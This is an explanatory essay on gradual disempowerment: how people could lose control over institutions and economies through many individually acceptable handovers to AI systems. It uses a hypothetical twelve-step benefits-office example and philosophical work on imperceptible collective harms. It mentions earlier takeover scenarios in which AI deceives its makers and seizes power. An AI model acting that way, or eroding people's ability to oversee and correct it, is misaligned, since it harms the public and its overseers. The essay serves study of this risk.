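# Gradual disempowerment through individually acceptable steps, and how to detect it

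## How people could lose influence without anyone making a bad decision

Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of people's ability to command resources or influence outcomes, caused by many separate handovers to artificial intelligence (AI) rather than a sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues named the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025. Most earlier writing about AI catastrophe had described a system that deceives its makers and seizes power. In the gradual scenario, the AI systems may do exactly what people ask, and the people asking have sensible reasons, such as lower cost, greater speed or fewer mistakes. By October 2026 the idea had reached a general audience, with CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

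People normally judge such choices by asking whether the new arrangement is better than the present one. Every change in a long series can pass that test, and the series can still lead to an outcome nobody would have chosen.

### A benefits office in twelve steps

In a hypothetical public office that decides disability benefit claims, forty caseworkers read the files, make the decisions and write to the claimants. A claimant who disagrees can ask a second caseworker to review the decision. Over about eight years, the office hands this work to an AI system.

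| Step | What the AI system takes over | What improves, compared with the step before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drafting decision letters, which a caseworker corrects and signs | Claimants hear two days sooner, in plainer language |
| 2 | Summarising each claimant's file | Caseworkers overlook fewer documents |
| 3 | Chasing missing papers | Fewer claims stall |
| 4 | Choosing which existing awards staff should re-examine | Staff find more mistakes per file than when they chose for themselves |
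| 5 | Recommending a decision, which a caseworker accepts or rejects | Claimants with the same facts get the same answer more often |
| 6 | Approving the simplest claims | Money arrives the same day, and a person still handles every refusal |
| 7 | Refusing claimants whose savings exceed the legal limit | They learn the answer at once, and a caseworker would have had to refuse them too |
| 8 | The files of twelve caseworkers who retire | The queue shortens and nobody loses a job |
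| 9 | Teaching new staff, who used to take a year-long course in benefit law | Recruits start within a week, with an assistant that answers their questions |
| 10 | Deciding all other claims, while caseworkers check one in twenty | In a trial the system made fewer errors than the caseworkers |
| 11 | Answering requests for a second look, which a caseworker confirms | The wait falls from four months to three days |
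| 12 | Checking the decisions, as the last caseworkers with the old training retire | The check covers every decision instead of one in twenty |

By the end, the office is faster and cheaper, and it makes fewer of the errors it tracks. Claimants can still ask for a review. But nobody in the office has studied benefit law or decided a claim unaided, so nobody there could tell whether the review is sound. If parliament told the office to treat carers more generously, the director would pass the instruction to the system and take the result on trust.

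Each row of the table describes a deployment decision, a choice by a company, office or person to let an AI system do something a person did before. Each decision is also an individually acceptable step, meaning that, compared with the situation just before it, it harms no one noticeably, breaks no rule and brings some benefit.

The baseline is the situation people compare a step with when they judge its effect, and in this office it changes with every step. By the time the director considers step 12, the few remaining caseworkers have been confirming nearly everything the system produces, so dropping their check loses almost nothing relative to step 11. A reader who objects to step 12 is probably comparing it with the office of eight years earlier, which is reasonable, but nobody in the story had the job of making that comparison.

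The office lost human influence, which is how much people's wishes change what an institution or system does. At the start, a claimant's objection could change a decision, and so could a caseworker's sense that a case was unusually hard. By the end, it is unclear whether either could.

The loss is cumulative, meaning that many steps together may produce a larger change than the sum of their separate effects. The office would still have had people able to review the system's decisions if it had kept either its old caseworkers or the course that trained their successors. Losing both removed the only people able to notice a mistake. An assessor who scored each step separately and added up the scores would miss this loss.

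Government agencies have taken some of these steps. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that picks welfare claims for staff to review (roughly step 4) and says that staff will make all decisions. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) reports that American state governments run unemployment claims through AI. In New Zealand, the Public Service Association's *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026) warned that the benefits ministry no longer has the staff to monitor its growing use of automated decisions. The association is a union campaigning against those cuts, so it is not a neutral source, but the combination of growing automation and too few staff to monitor it is what matters in the later rows of the table.

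A South African case shows that a sequence of individually acceptable steps can be stopped. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) recounts that the High Court found the automated vetting system for a social relief grant unconstitutional and invalid, and that the government has appealed. The constitution gives courts a standard that stays the same each time such a system is upgraded.

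### The argument of Kulveit and colleagues

Kulveit and colleagues think that something like this could happen to whole economies, cultures and states. They presented the argument at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025 under the title *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. The argument has six claims, each depending on the one before.

The paper starts from the observation that large societal systems serve people fairly well. It calls this alignment, meaning only how far a system satisfies what people want, so an aligned system can still be unjust. Nothing about an economy or a state guarantees that it will be aligned.

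They next argue that both explicit and implicit mechanisms have kept these systems aligned so far. The explicit ones include voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The implicit ones exist because institutions cannot run without human work and thought. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. An economy in which people do most of the earning and buying will mostly make things that people want, without anyone having planned it. States need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, which gives them a reason to educate people and keep them reasonably content. Soldiers can also refuse orders. In the benefits office, the request for a second look is an explicit mechanism, while the caseworker who cannot bring herself to refuse a dying man on a technicality is an implicit one. Kulveit and colleagues suspect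 that the implicit kind matters more, and that people underrate it because they have never lived without it.

They conclude that both kinds of control weaken as institutions come to need people less. Workers without wages have less to spend and cannot threaten to strike. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens are educated or loyal. The argument depends on this third claim, and the evidence for it is indirect. The closest precedent they offer is the rentier state, a country funded by oil or similar revenue instead of taxes on its people, so its rulers have less need to listen to them. But oil states still need human officials and police, so they show only part of the effect. And a country with working elections might keep its explicit controls long after it stopped needing its voters' labour.

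Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it would, and their remaining claims explain why. Economies and states already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. These societal systems also affect one another, so a company with growing economic power can use that power to change the law. If several of them drift away from human interests at once, people end up disempowered, perhaps so much that they cannot secure their own survival.

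Firms have several reasons to keep handing work to AI systems. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that does not. Anyone with enough computing power can copy an AI system, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must also deal with minimum wages, safety standards and social contributions for their workers, and few comparable obligations apply to software. Once a job looks likely to disappear, firms and students stop putting money and years into learning it, which makes the handover harder to avoid. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment, and step 9 in the benefits office is a small example of it.

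Governments have reason to adopt AI because they need to keep up with rival states and balance their budgets. They may also like that an AI system under their control does not take bribes, build a power base or object on principle, though citizens might not see that last quality as an advantage. In private life, AI systems appeal to people by offering more patience and affection than other people can. As more of social and cultural life passes through these systems, people who avoid them miss out on more.

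A healthy system can sometimes correct a failing one, as when a state regulates a market, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the channels between systems carry harmful influence as readily as helpful influence. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape policy and public attitudes. A repair can also move the problem somewhere else. Suppose wages collapse, and the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can eat, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes, so the economic problem has become a political one. And because companies, governments and individuals face similar incentives at the same time, there may be no unaffected system left to correct the others. Correction could therefore fail, but these points don't establish that it usually will. The South African judgment came through one of these same channels.

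Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, and may even grow richer through investments or state payments, while their share of economic and political decisions shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run activity outbids them for land, energy and raw materials. Relative disempowerment is much harder to spot because the usual signs of trouble are missing. In a simplified model in their paper, wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete, so anyone relying on wages as a warning would be falsely reassured for years. This is partly why Kulveit and colleagues want separate indicators of human influence, such as AI's share of GDP.

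### A projection, with older versions

Parts of the argument predate the term "gradual disempowerment". Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, predicted that machine learning would favour goals that are easy to measure over those people care about, and that there might be no single moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, named "diffusion of responsibility" as a type of risk from AI and compared it to lead in food, which does harm even though no single meal contains enough to notice. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes an accumulative risk in which smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a triggering event causes collapse. The slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe needs no such trigger.

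All of this is projection. Nobody has measured a society-wide loss of human influence to AI, and Kulveit and colleagues attach neither a probability nor a date to their scenario. Even *Gradual disempowerment*, a sympathetic account from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, calls its likelihood very uncertain and lists the objection that capable AI systems would help people solve the problem. Carl Shulman raised a version of this objection in a 2019 comment on Christiano's post, arguing that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the damage, so a long slow decline would be unstable. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse and leave out organised opposition.

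Evidence from workplaces is narrower. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* describes an April 2026 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of more than 20 companies. In the AI applications the researchers examined, workers did more supervision of automated systems and less manual operation, with no consistent change in the skills they needed. This shift could be an intermediate stage of the process in the benefits-office story, but it could equally be an ordinary improvement in people's jobs.

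The ambiguity arises because people can lose a task without losing influence. Steps 1 to 3 freed the caseworkers from drafting letters and chasing papers and probably left them more time for difficult claims, so human influence over the decisions may well have risen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats AI doing a job that people once did as an existential worry only when people permanently lose the practical means to challenge decisions and change the arrangements. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) similarly expresses little concern about individuals who merely defer to an AI.

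In the benefits office, we can look for the line between helpful augmentation and loss of influence by asking what it would take to go back. After step 5, the office would only need to issue a memo. After step 9, it would need a year of teaching and someone still there who could teach. After step 12, it would have to find expertise in other offices, if they had kept any. No such test exists yet for society at large, and Kulveit and colleagues list this distinction among the questions that still need research.

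Three questions therefore apply to any chain of small steps, whether it comes from a philosopher's example, a company's product history or a court file. The first is what baseline was used to judge each step acceptable. The benefits office always used the situation just before that step. The second is what measurement could have shown the total change. The office tracked speed, cost and errors, which all improved, but never counted the people who could still decide a claim unaided, who fell from forty to zero. The third is who could answer for the result. The director who approved step 12 and whoever approved the eleven earlier steps can each hold the other responsible, and those earlier approvals were each sound at the time.

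## A thousand people who each add an unnoticeable amount of pain

In the benefits office, a single director could have looked back over all twelve steps. When a thousand people take one step each, each has the better excuse that the outcome would have been the same without them. Philosophers have argued about this excuse for half a century, mostly using invented cases in which the total harm is obvious but each person's part is too small to notice.

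Jonathan Glover gave one of the first examples of a serious harm made up of unnoticeable ones in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. Each bandit eats one villager's bowl of beans, so each has plainly left one person hungry. A week later they want to go back, but some of them feel guilty. One bandit points out that every bowl holds a hundred beans and nobody would notice the loss of one, so this time each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go as hungry as before, but every bandit is sure that he has harmed nobody.

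Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, quotes Glover's answer, the Principle of Divisibility: if it takes a hundred acts like mine to cause a detectable harm, I have caused a hundredth of it. By this principle, the second raid was exactly as bad as the first. But Spiekermann finds Glover's defence weak because it mostly consists of pointing out how unpleasant the alternative is. Dividing up totals also leads to bad choices in other cases. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines five people who together save 25 lives when four of them would have been enough. Each gets credit for five lives, which would seem to justify the unnecessary fifth rescuer in joining the group while someone else, whom only he could have saved, dies.

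Derek Parfit's Harmless Torturers case, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), replaces the beans with pain. Each of a thousand torturers used to turn up one victim's machine by a thousand notches. Now each torturer presses a button that turns up all thousand machines by one notch. The victims end up in the same agony, yet no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Later writers mostly use a version with one victim, and in Warren Quinn's version the victim turns the dial himself.

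### The excuse in two premises

Elga (2023) gives the most careful statement of this excuse, but rejects it, in *Against the no-difference argument*. In his example, a thousand people each decide independently whether to raise a hand, and a "discomfort machine" zaps a victim at a power level equal to the number of hands raised. Level 0 causes no discomfort and level 1,000 causes horrible discomfort, but the victim cannot tell adjacent levels apart. Nobody gains anything from raising a hand, and the question is whether you may raise yours.

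The no-difference argument concludes that you may, from two premises:

1. Raising your hand is certain not to make the victim worse off.
2. If an act is certain not to make the victim worse off, it is permissible.

"Certain" here means that however many other people raise their hands, the victim is no worse off if you raise yours than if you don't. The first premise therefore depends on what Elga calls No Threshold, the claim that for every level from 0 to 999, the next level up is not worse. People believe this because the victim cannot tell neighbouring levels apart, and because they assume that one discomfort is worse than another only if the sufferer can tell them apart.

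The second premise depends on a general principle that Elga calls Permissible. Under this principle, you may do something if only one person's well-being is at stake and your act would not leave that person worse off in any possible situation.

In this argument, each person compares what happens if they act with what happens if they alone hold back and everyone else does as planned. The person who raises the 778th hand compares level 778 with level 777, and nobody has a reason to compare level 778 with zero.

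### A small chance of a large harm

Kagan thinks the excuse fails because each act might make a difference. His main example is a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases have no effect on the farm, but every 25th one leads the butcher to order another crate. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens the shop has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer:

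1/25 × 25 chickens = 1 chicken

On average, then, buying one chicken causes one chicken's suffering, even though 24 purchases out of 25 change nothing. The average doesn't depend on the size of the crate. With 144 chickens to a crate, the chance that a purchase changes anything falls to 1 in 144, but the harm if it does rises to the suffering of 144 chickens.

Strictly, whether a purchase makes a difference depends on the day's total, not on the customer's place in the queue. If the shop sells 67 chickens, none of the 67 purchases makes a difference, not even the 50th, because 66 sales would also have led to two crates. If it sells 75, every purchase makes a difference, because 74 sales would have led to only two crates instead of three. A customer who has no idea of the total should still put the chance that their purchase makes a difference at 1 in 25.

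Kagan also counts the good each act does. Suppose n people act, causing total harm B and total benefit g. Each act does g/n of good for certain and has a 1/n chance of triggering all of the harm. Its expected effect is g/n − B/n, which is negative whenever the total harm exceeds the total benefit.

The same calculation applies to the discomfort machine if it has thresholds. Suppose level 1,000 causes 1,000 more units of discomfort than level 0. If the whole increase comes at one unknown level, each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of adding 1,000 units. If it comes in ten jumps of 100 units, each person has a 10 in 1,000 chance of adding 100. The expected harm is one unit either way. Chappell (2021) points out in *Parfit's Ethics* that in Parfit's version with a thousand victims, a single press adds as much pain on average as fully torturing one person.

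A chicken order obviously has a threshold. It is less obvious that pain does, but Kagan tries to prove that it must. If we ask the victim at every level whether he is in pain, he says no at level 0 and yes at level 1,000. His answer therefore has to change somewhere, and the level where it changes must feel different from the one before. The change may be slight, perhaps a moment's hesitation, or a complaint of mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten.

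He also explains how people could miss it. The victim might find no difference between levels 66 and 67 when he compares them with each other, yet find that level 67 feels different from level 0 while level 66 doesn't. The benefits office compared only neighbouring steps.

### Missing thresholds and distant ones

Julia Nefsky replied in 2011 that Kagan's proof has a gap. Spiekermann explains it with a victim who is asked at each level whether it feels just like the last one and whether he is in pain. At one level, he says that it feels the same and that he is not in pain. At the next, he again says that it feels the same, but now he says that he is in pain. Both answers may be accurate, since the change in his second answer doesn't show that he felt a difference between the levels.

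Hedden's *Consequentialism and Collective Action* quotes another of Nefsky's examples, which involves no sensations. Two poor communities have an equal claim to a large supply of water, and fairness requires a roughly equal split. Moving a few drops from one side to the other doesn't make the split any less fair, but moving enough of them would. Kagan's method doesn't apply here, because there is no victim who could report feeling a difference. Human influence over an institution is more like fairness than pain in this respect, so this example is more worrying for anyone who hopes to find the step at which people lost control.

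Hedden answers by separating pains that the victim can't tell apart from pains that are exactly equal, which are easy to confuse. A may seem the same as B, and B the same as C, while A and C are plainly different. But if every level were exactly as painful as the one below it, level 1,000 would be exactly as painful as level 0, which it isn't. So at least one step changes the pain, whether or not the victim can tell which. The same reasoning applies to being exactly as fair. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms*, a 2013 reply to Nefsky, takes a similar view, that many contributions each make a very small difference. If that is wrong, a few of them set off large changes.

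Nefsky could still insist that a difference in pain matters only if the sufferer notices it. *Making a vague difference* (Gunnemyr 2024) finds that the leading theories of vagueness imply a threshold in every case of this kind, though not necessarily one that anyone can perceive. It seems fair to conclude that Nefsky did not refute Kagan's claim, even though Kagan did not prove it.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, accepts that thresholds exist but disputes the calculation of a purchase's expected effect. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts in his basement at the start of each month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and lets a neighbour have the rest cheaply as stove fuel. If he ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 for the next one. Crossing that threshold would add 5,000 shirts, so for one purchase to cause one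 extra shirt on average, its chance of being decisive would have to be 1 in 5,000. But a purchase is decisive only if Richard makes exactly 18,000 other sales, which is 2,000 more than in his best month, so both that chance and the expected effect are close to zero.

Richard's unsold shirts are a buffer, slack that absorbs small changes before they reach the decision-maker. Real supply chains have buffers too. Shops throw meat away or sell it for dog food, and a power station does not respond when one household switches off its lights. Budolfson concludes that the number of people involved matters less than the distance to the nearest tipping point. Kagan's 1/n is correct only for someone who knows nothing about that distance.

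Hedden replies that buffers move thresholds further apart without removing them, and that a change that does get through is usually bigger. Slack that absorbs changes for one year may also fail to absorb them for ten, because lower profits this year leave less money to invest in cattle the next. Budolfson's example stipulates that Richard is far from his tipping point, but nobody, including the farmers, has comparable figures for the world's chicken farms. The expected harm of an act can also be far below the average and still matter. If one chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of a hundred chicken dinners, an expected effect of a hundredth of a chicken is enough to count against buying one.

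The two disagree mostly about what ordinary people know. A buyer can rely on Budolfson's argument if they have good evidence that a system is nowhere near a threshold, but not if they merely assume there is some slack.

### Elga's lottery

Elga's own argument doesn't depend on reports of pain or on an estimate of where a threshold lies. He uses all 1,001 levels of the machine, but the reasoning is the same with four. Suppose the levels run from 0 to 3 and the victim can't tell adjacent levels apart, but level 3 is much worse than level 0.

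You must choose between two lotteries for the victim. Each has three equally likely results, decided by the same draw.

| Draw | Lower lottery | Higher lottery |
|---|---|---|
| A | Level 0 | Level 1 |
| B | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| C | Level 2 | Level 3 |

Now assume that No Threshold and Permissible are both true, and see what follows.

1. Whichever draw comes up, the higher lottery puts the victim exactly one level above the lower one. By No Threshold, one level up is never worse. So there is no draw in which the higher lottery leaves the victim worse off.
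2. By Permissible, you may therefore choose the higher lottery.
3. Elga adds a premise called Harm: if you may subject someone to one prospect instead of another, the first is not worse for them. So the higher lottery is not worse than the lower one.
4. Now ignore the rows and look only at the chances. Both lotteries give a one-third chance of level 1 and a one-third chance of level 2. In the lower lottery the remaining third goes to level 0, and in the higher lottery it goes to level 3.
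5. A further premise, Worsen, covers swaps of this kind. If you replace one possible result with a much worse one that is equally likely, and leave all the other chances alone, you make the prospect worse. So the higher lottery is worse than the lower one.

Steps 3 and 5 contradict each other, so No Threshold and Permissible cannot both be true. The no-difference argument depends on both, so it fails.

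Anyone who wants to save the argument has to reject Harm or Worsen, and both are hard to reject. Harm looks safe because only one victim's discomfort is at stake and nobody has made any promises. To support Worsen, Elga imagines a ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of a billion dollars. Nobody would trade it for a ticket with the same chance of a year of extreme discomfort, and adding identical side prizes to both tickets would not change anyone's mind.

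Elga adapted the idea from Zach Barnett, who in 2018 used several people where Elga uses several possible outcomes. In a four-level version of Barnett's argument, three victims at levels 0, 1 and 2 each go up by one. The group now has people at levels 1, 2 and 3, just as if one person had gone from 0 to 3 and the others had stayed put. The group is clearly worse off than before, so at least one of the small increases must have hurt somebody. Critics questioned the principles about group well-being that this argument depends on. Elga's version doesn't need those principles because it has only one victim.

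The lottery does not show which of the two claims is false. Either No Threshold is false, and some increase in power does make the victim worse off, or Permissible is false, and an act can be wrong even though it is certain to leave the victim no worse off. A variation by Hedden shows why somebody might reject Permissible. Suppose that each extra switch makes the pain slightly stronger but also changes its type, from throbbing to burning and back again. A slightly stronger burning pain may be neither better nor worse than a throbbing one, nor exactly as bad. Philosophers call two such pains "on a par". No single step then makes the victim worse off, but the victim still ends up far worse off than at the start.

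Whether you may flip a switch in that case depends on the right theory of choice under uncertainty. Miriam Schoenfield defends a principle that would allow it. Hedden favours a rival, Prospectism, which forbids it if you have no idea how many others will flip. The middle outcomes are equally likely whether or not you flip, so they cancel out, as levels 1 and 2 did in the lottery. That leaves a chance of the worst outcome if you flip and an equal chance of the best if you don't. If you knew exactly how many others would flip, Prospectism would also allow you to flip.

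Elga refutes only the claim that an act is permissible because it is certain to make no difference for the worse. He expressly leaves aside the excuse that an act might make a difference but the chance is too small to matter, which is the excuse that Budolfson's buffers support. He also doesn't prove that raising your hand is wrong, since it could be permissible for some other reason. These limits matter a great deal when an act has benefits, but they hardly matter for the discomfort machine, where raising a hand does no good and even a minute chance of harm is reason enough not to do it.

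### Blame without a difference

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for each person's effect. Parfit proposed that an act that harms no one may still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. Nefsky quotes and then questions this principle in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*. One difficulty is deciding which acts belong to the set. A torturer can say that the other 999 presses caused the agony and that his own doesn't belong with them because it changed nothing.

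Parfit tried to answer this by picking out the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. If two people shoot the same man at the same moment, each can say that he would have died anyway, but the smallest group that could have saved him includes both, so both acted wrongly. The rule works badly for the torturers, because if leaving one person out of a harmful group never makes a difference, it seems the group can always be made smaller. Parfit conceded in 1986 that his more detailed principles did not cover the acts he had wanted to condemn.

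Spiekermann suggests a repair. If the victim notices a change of two levels but never of one, each torturer belongs to many pairs whose joint choice the victim would feel. A press counts as contributing to expected harm if it belongs to at least one such group and the other members might still press or not press. On this view, if the other 999 have already pressed their buttons and cannot undo it, the last torturer does nothing wrong by pressing his, though Parfit was inclined to think that he acts wrongly.

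Christopher Kutz takes another approach, holding people accountable for what a group does if they meant to do their part in a shared project. The torturers may well have had such a project, but motorists who warm the climate don't, and neither do competing companies.

Nefsky's own solution is that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. She applies this to another of Parfit's cases, in which ten thousand people each have a pint of water and ten thousand men are thirsty in the desert. The water is poured into a cart and shared among the men, so each pint gives each man an extra ten-thousandth of a pint, about a drop. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, distinguishes contributions that make progress from superfluous ones. Her test, from a 2017 paper, is whether the outcome might still fail to come about partly because too few people act. Adding a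 pint therefore helps while the cart might still leave half empty, but is superfluous once the cart is certain to carry enough.

Nefsky (2023) argues in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* that theories which ignore usefulness cannot explain why anyone should give water in particular. If the point were only to show solidarity with the thirsty men, a donor could hold up a banner instead of giving a pint of water.

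Nefsky's critics doubt that helping gives people a reason to act when they seem unable to make a difference. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, argues that her account fails standards she set for rival accounts, including that a reason should connect properly with the act it is supposed to support. James Fanciullo, in *What is the point of helping?*, argues that the account gives the wrong results in some cases, and that any reason people have to act in such situations must be something other than helping. Almost everyone in this literature is trying to explain why the thousandth torturer is to blame, but they have not agreed on a theory.

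### A thousand firms

Suppose a thousand accountancy firms train their juniors by having them do routine bookkeeping, and each firm then hands that work to an AI system. Clients get their accounts sooner and pay less, and no firm breaks any rule. A firm that stops training juniors can still hire experienced accountants who learned the trade elsewhere. But if enough firms stop, there will be no experienced accountants left to hire, and eventually nobody will be able to check the AI systems' work without relying on another AI system.

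A managing partner who says "one firm more or less makes no difference" may mean that her firm's decision is certain to harm no one, which Elga's lottery gives her reason to doubt. Or she may mean that her firm is very unlikely to be the one that matters, which is Budolfson's point. That is a much better defence for her than it would be for a torturer, because her decision does some good.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this changes. Suppose each firm's switch to AI is worth one unit to the firm and its clients, and losing independent checking would harm society by 3,000 units. If the partner knows nothing about where the threshold lies, Kagan's formula gives an expected harm of 3,000/1,000, or three units, against a benefit of one, so she should not switch. But suppose she believes that the supply of accountants will collapse once 600 firms have switched, and expects about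 900 to switch whatever she decides. The chance that her firm is decisive might then be 1 in 10,000, which makes the expected harm 0.3 units, so she should switch. A torturer with the same chance of being decisive would have no benefit to weigh against the expected harm. If all thousand partners reason as she does, their firms and clients gain 1,000 units in total and society loses 3,000, even though no partner has miscalculated.

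Competition strengthens her case. If her firm holds back and charges more, some clients may move to a rival that uses AI, so she loses business and preserves very little human bookkeeping. *When is inefficacy objectionable*, a 2020 essay, accepts this kind of excuse when everyone else is certain to cause the harm whatever you do, because refusing to join in is then pointless and the fault is theirs. But a thousand partners cannot all excuse themselves by blaming the other 999. Under Nefsky's test, the excuse depends on the loss being inevitable. As long as enough firms might keep training people, each one that stops is helping to cause the shortage.

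Benefits weaken Elga's argument less than Kagan's, although Elga's machine example includes none. Suppose a single client receives all the gains and losses, and the level is the number of firms that have switched. If level 1,000 is much worse for this client than level 0, even counting the faster and cheaper accounts, the lottery works as before. No one can then consistently believe that every switch left the client no worse off overall, that such switches are always permissible, and that the final result is much worse. Perhaps someone overlooked a small loss. Or perhaps cheaper accounts and independent checking can't be measured on a common scale, so each switch was on a par with the situation before it, like the burning and throbbing pains.

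The argument is weakest in its claim about the last level. Elga can stipulate that level 1,000 is horrible, but the claim that a fully automated profession would be much worse than the present one is a prediction. A partner who doesn't believe it has no reason to be troubled by the lottery, so the case against her has to begin with evidence about where the steps lead.

The firms differ from the torturers even more in timing. On the discomfort machine, each person adds the same amount, and Spiekermann explicitly assumes that only the number of contributors matters. Deployments are rarely interchangeable in this way. The benefits office lost its last competent reviewers through two steps that would each have done little damage without the other, and separate organisations can do the same to a whole profession. For example, one institution might close the last college that trains accountants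 from scratch, and years later a large firm might dismiss the last people who trained there.

Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, calls this a compound case, in which harm occurs only when enough contributions of different kinds come together. The first premise of the no-difference argument is false here, and we don't need a lottery to show it. Closing the college was never certain to be harmless, because the trained staff might later be gone. Given the other, each of the two decisions determined whether the harm occurred. An assessor who compares each decision with the situation just before it will attribute all the harm to the dismissals and none to the closure. To find the closure's effect, someone would have to assess it again after the dismissals, but few organisations revisit a decision that caused no trouble at the time.

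Later steps can also use up the slack that made earlier ones safe. Richard prints new T-shirts every month, so his buffer stays about the same size, but a pool of experienced accountants shrinks with every retirement if nobody is training replacements. The first firms to stop training may have been right that the profession had plenty of people to spare, but the nine-hundredth firm cannot rely on their estimate because the pool has since shrunk. It would therefore be useful to measure the remaining pool, just as a voltmeter beside the torture machine would show a rise that the victim cannot feel. Counting complaints would miss the change, as would asking the victim whether this notch feels worse than the last.

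Unlike the torturers, the thousand firms probably don't share responsibility for the result equally. Spiekermann notes that when one person repeats a small act many times, as a motorist does over a year, we can judge the whole pattern, which may do perceptible harm. A company that supplies the same AI system to all thousand firms has also made one large contribution, however small each sale was. It is harder to say how responsible the small firms are. Kahn argues that people who contribute to such harms have a duty to work towards an authority that can prevent them reliably and fairly, and a shorter-term duty to hold back when serious harm is close and restraint could still help avert it. For the partner, that might mean campaigning for a rule that every firm must train a minimum number of accountants. She would lose little if her competitors had to follow the same rule, and she could no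 longer say that her own firm's choice was futile.

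## One person who accepts a thousand small steps

Unlike the accountancy partners, who could each point to 999 others, the man in Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990) makes every choice himself. He agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he cannot feel the difference between any setting and the next. Once a week he may turn the dial up by one for $10,000, but he may never turn it down. Before each choice he can try out any settings he likes, so he knows how the high ones feel. At 1,000 he would have $10 million, but he would be in so much pain for the rest of his life that he would gladly give back all the money to return to 0.

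He prefers each setting to the one below it, up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. These preferences form a cycle, which violates standard theories of rational choice. Yet each preference looks sensible, and most people would probably share them.

A company or country that hands its work to AI is more like the self-torturer than the torturers. Each torturer controlled one press of a button and gained nothing from it. The self-torturer makes every choice himself and profits each time, so he can't use the no-difference argument to blame anyone else. He also can't go back, and the later steps in the benefits office example were nearly as hard to reverse.

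The comparison with gradual disempowerment fails in two ways. The person can try setting 1,000 before he starts, but nobody can try a fully automated economy and then go back. He also suffers the pain himself, while a company may keep the savings from automation and leave other people with the loss of influence. The comparison therefore fits a whole society best, if a society can be said to choose at all.

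### Stopping at a setting chosen beforehand

Quinn thinks the man should look at the whole series before he starts, choose a reasonable setting and stop there. The choice will be a little arbitrary. Luke Elson applies the puzzle to climate policy in the University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026). He would take £50,000 for an occasional ache in the arm, and admits that £40,000 or £60,000 would be just as reasonable. People often live with rough limits like this, such as eight hours' sleep or 2°C of global warming. Elson thinks we should keep to them even though a slightly different number would have done as well.

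It is harder to say why the man should keep to his plan when he reaches his stopping point. Suppose he planned to stop at setting 300. Setting 301 feels the same as 300 and pays another $10,000, just like every earlier step. People normally drop a plan when they see that they would do better without it.

Quinn answers that a reasonable plan still binds the man if he correctly anticipated all the facts when he made it. He knew from the start that 301 would feel like 300, so he has learned nothing that would justify a change. Michael Bratman, a philosopher who works on intention and planning, says the man should ask whether he would regret changing his mind. If he ignores his limit at 300, he will have the same reason to go on at 301, and should expect to continue to 1,000.

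Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), reply that taking one more step than planned need not lead a rational person to keep going. Someone who planned to stop at setting 25 might stop at 26 instead. In their version she would be $100,000 richer and would notice no extra pain, so it is hard to see what she did wrong. They are probably right about a clear-headed individual. Bratman's prediction seems more plausible for an organisation, because when a board overrides its own limit on the ground that the next step is small, its managers learn that this argument works.

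White (2015) argues in *The Problem of Self-Torture* that plans have another weakness. Suppose the man never made a plan, but vaguely assumed that he would stop before the pain got too bad, and ended up at 1,000. He has clearly made a mistake, but he hasn't broken a resolution, so a theory about keeping resolutions can't explain where he went wrong.

White's solution also relies on a plan, but the man doesn't need to have made one. At each setting, he should ask whether going one step further could have been part of a plan that was reasonable at the outset. If not, he should stop, regardless of his intentions. White says the error is to judge each setting against the "shifting baseline" of the one before.

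White uses a method from the philosopher Erik Carlson to work out which plans are reasonable. The man should stop at the highest setting that he prefers to every lower one. If neighbouring settings are too alike to rank, he can compare widely spaced ones, such as 0, 50, 100 and 150. If he prefers 300 to every lower setting on that list, but 350 is clearly worse than one of the earlier settings, he should stop at 300.

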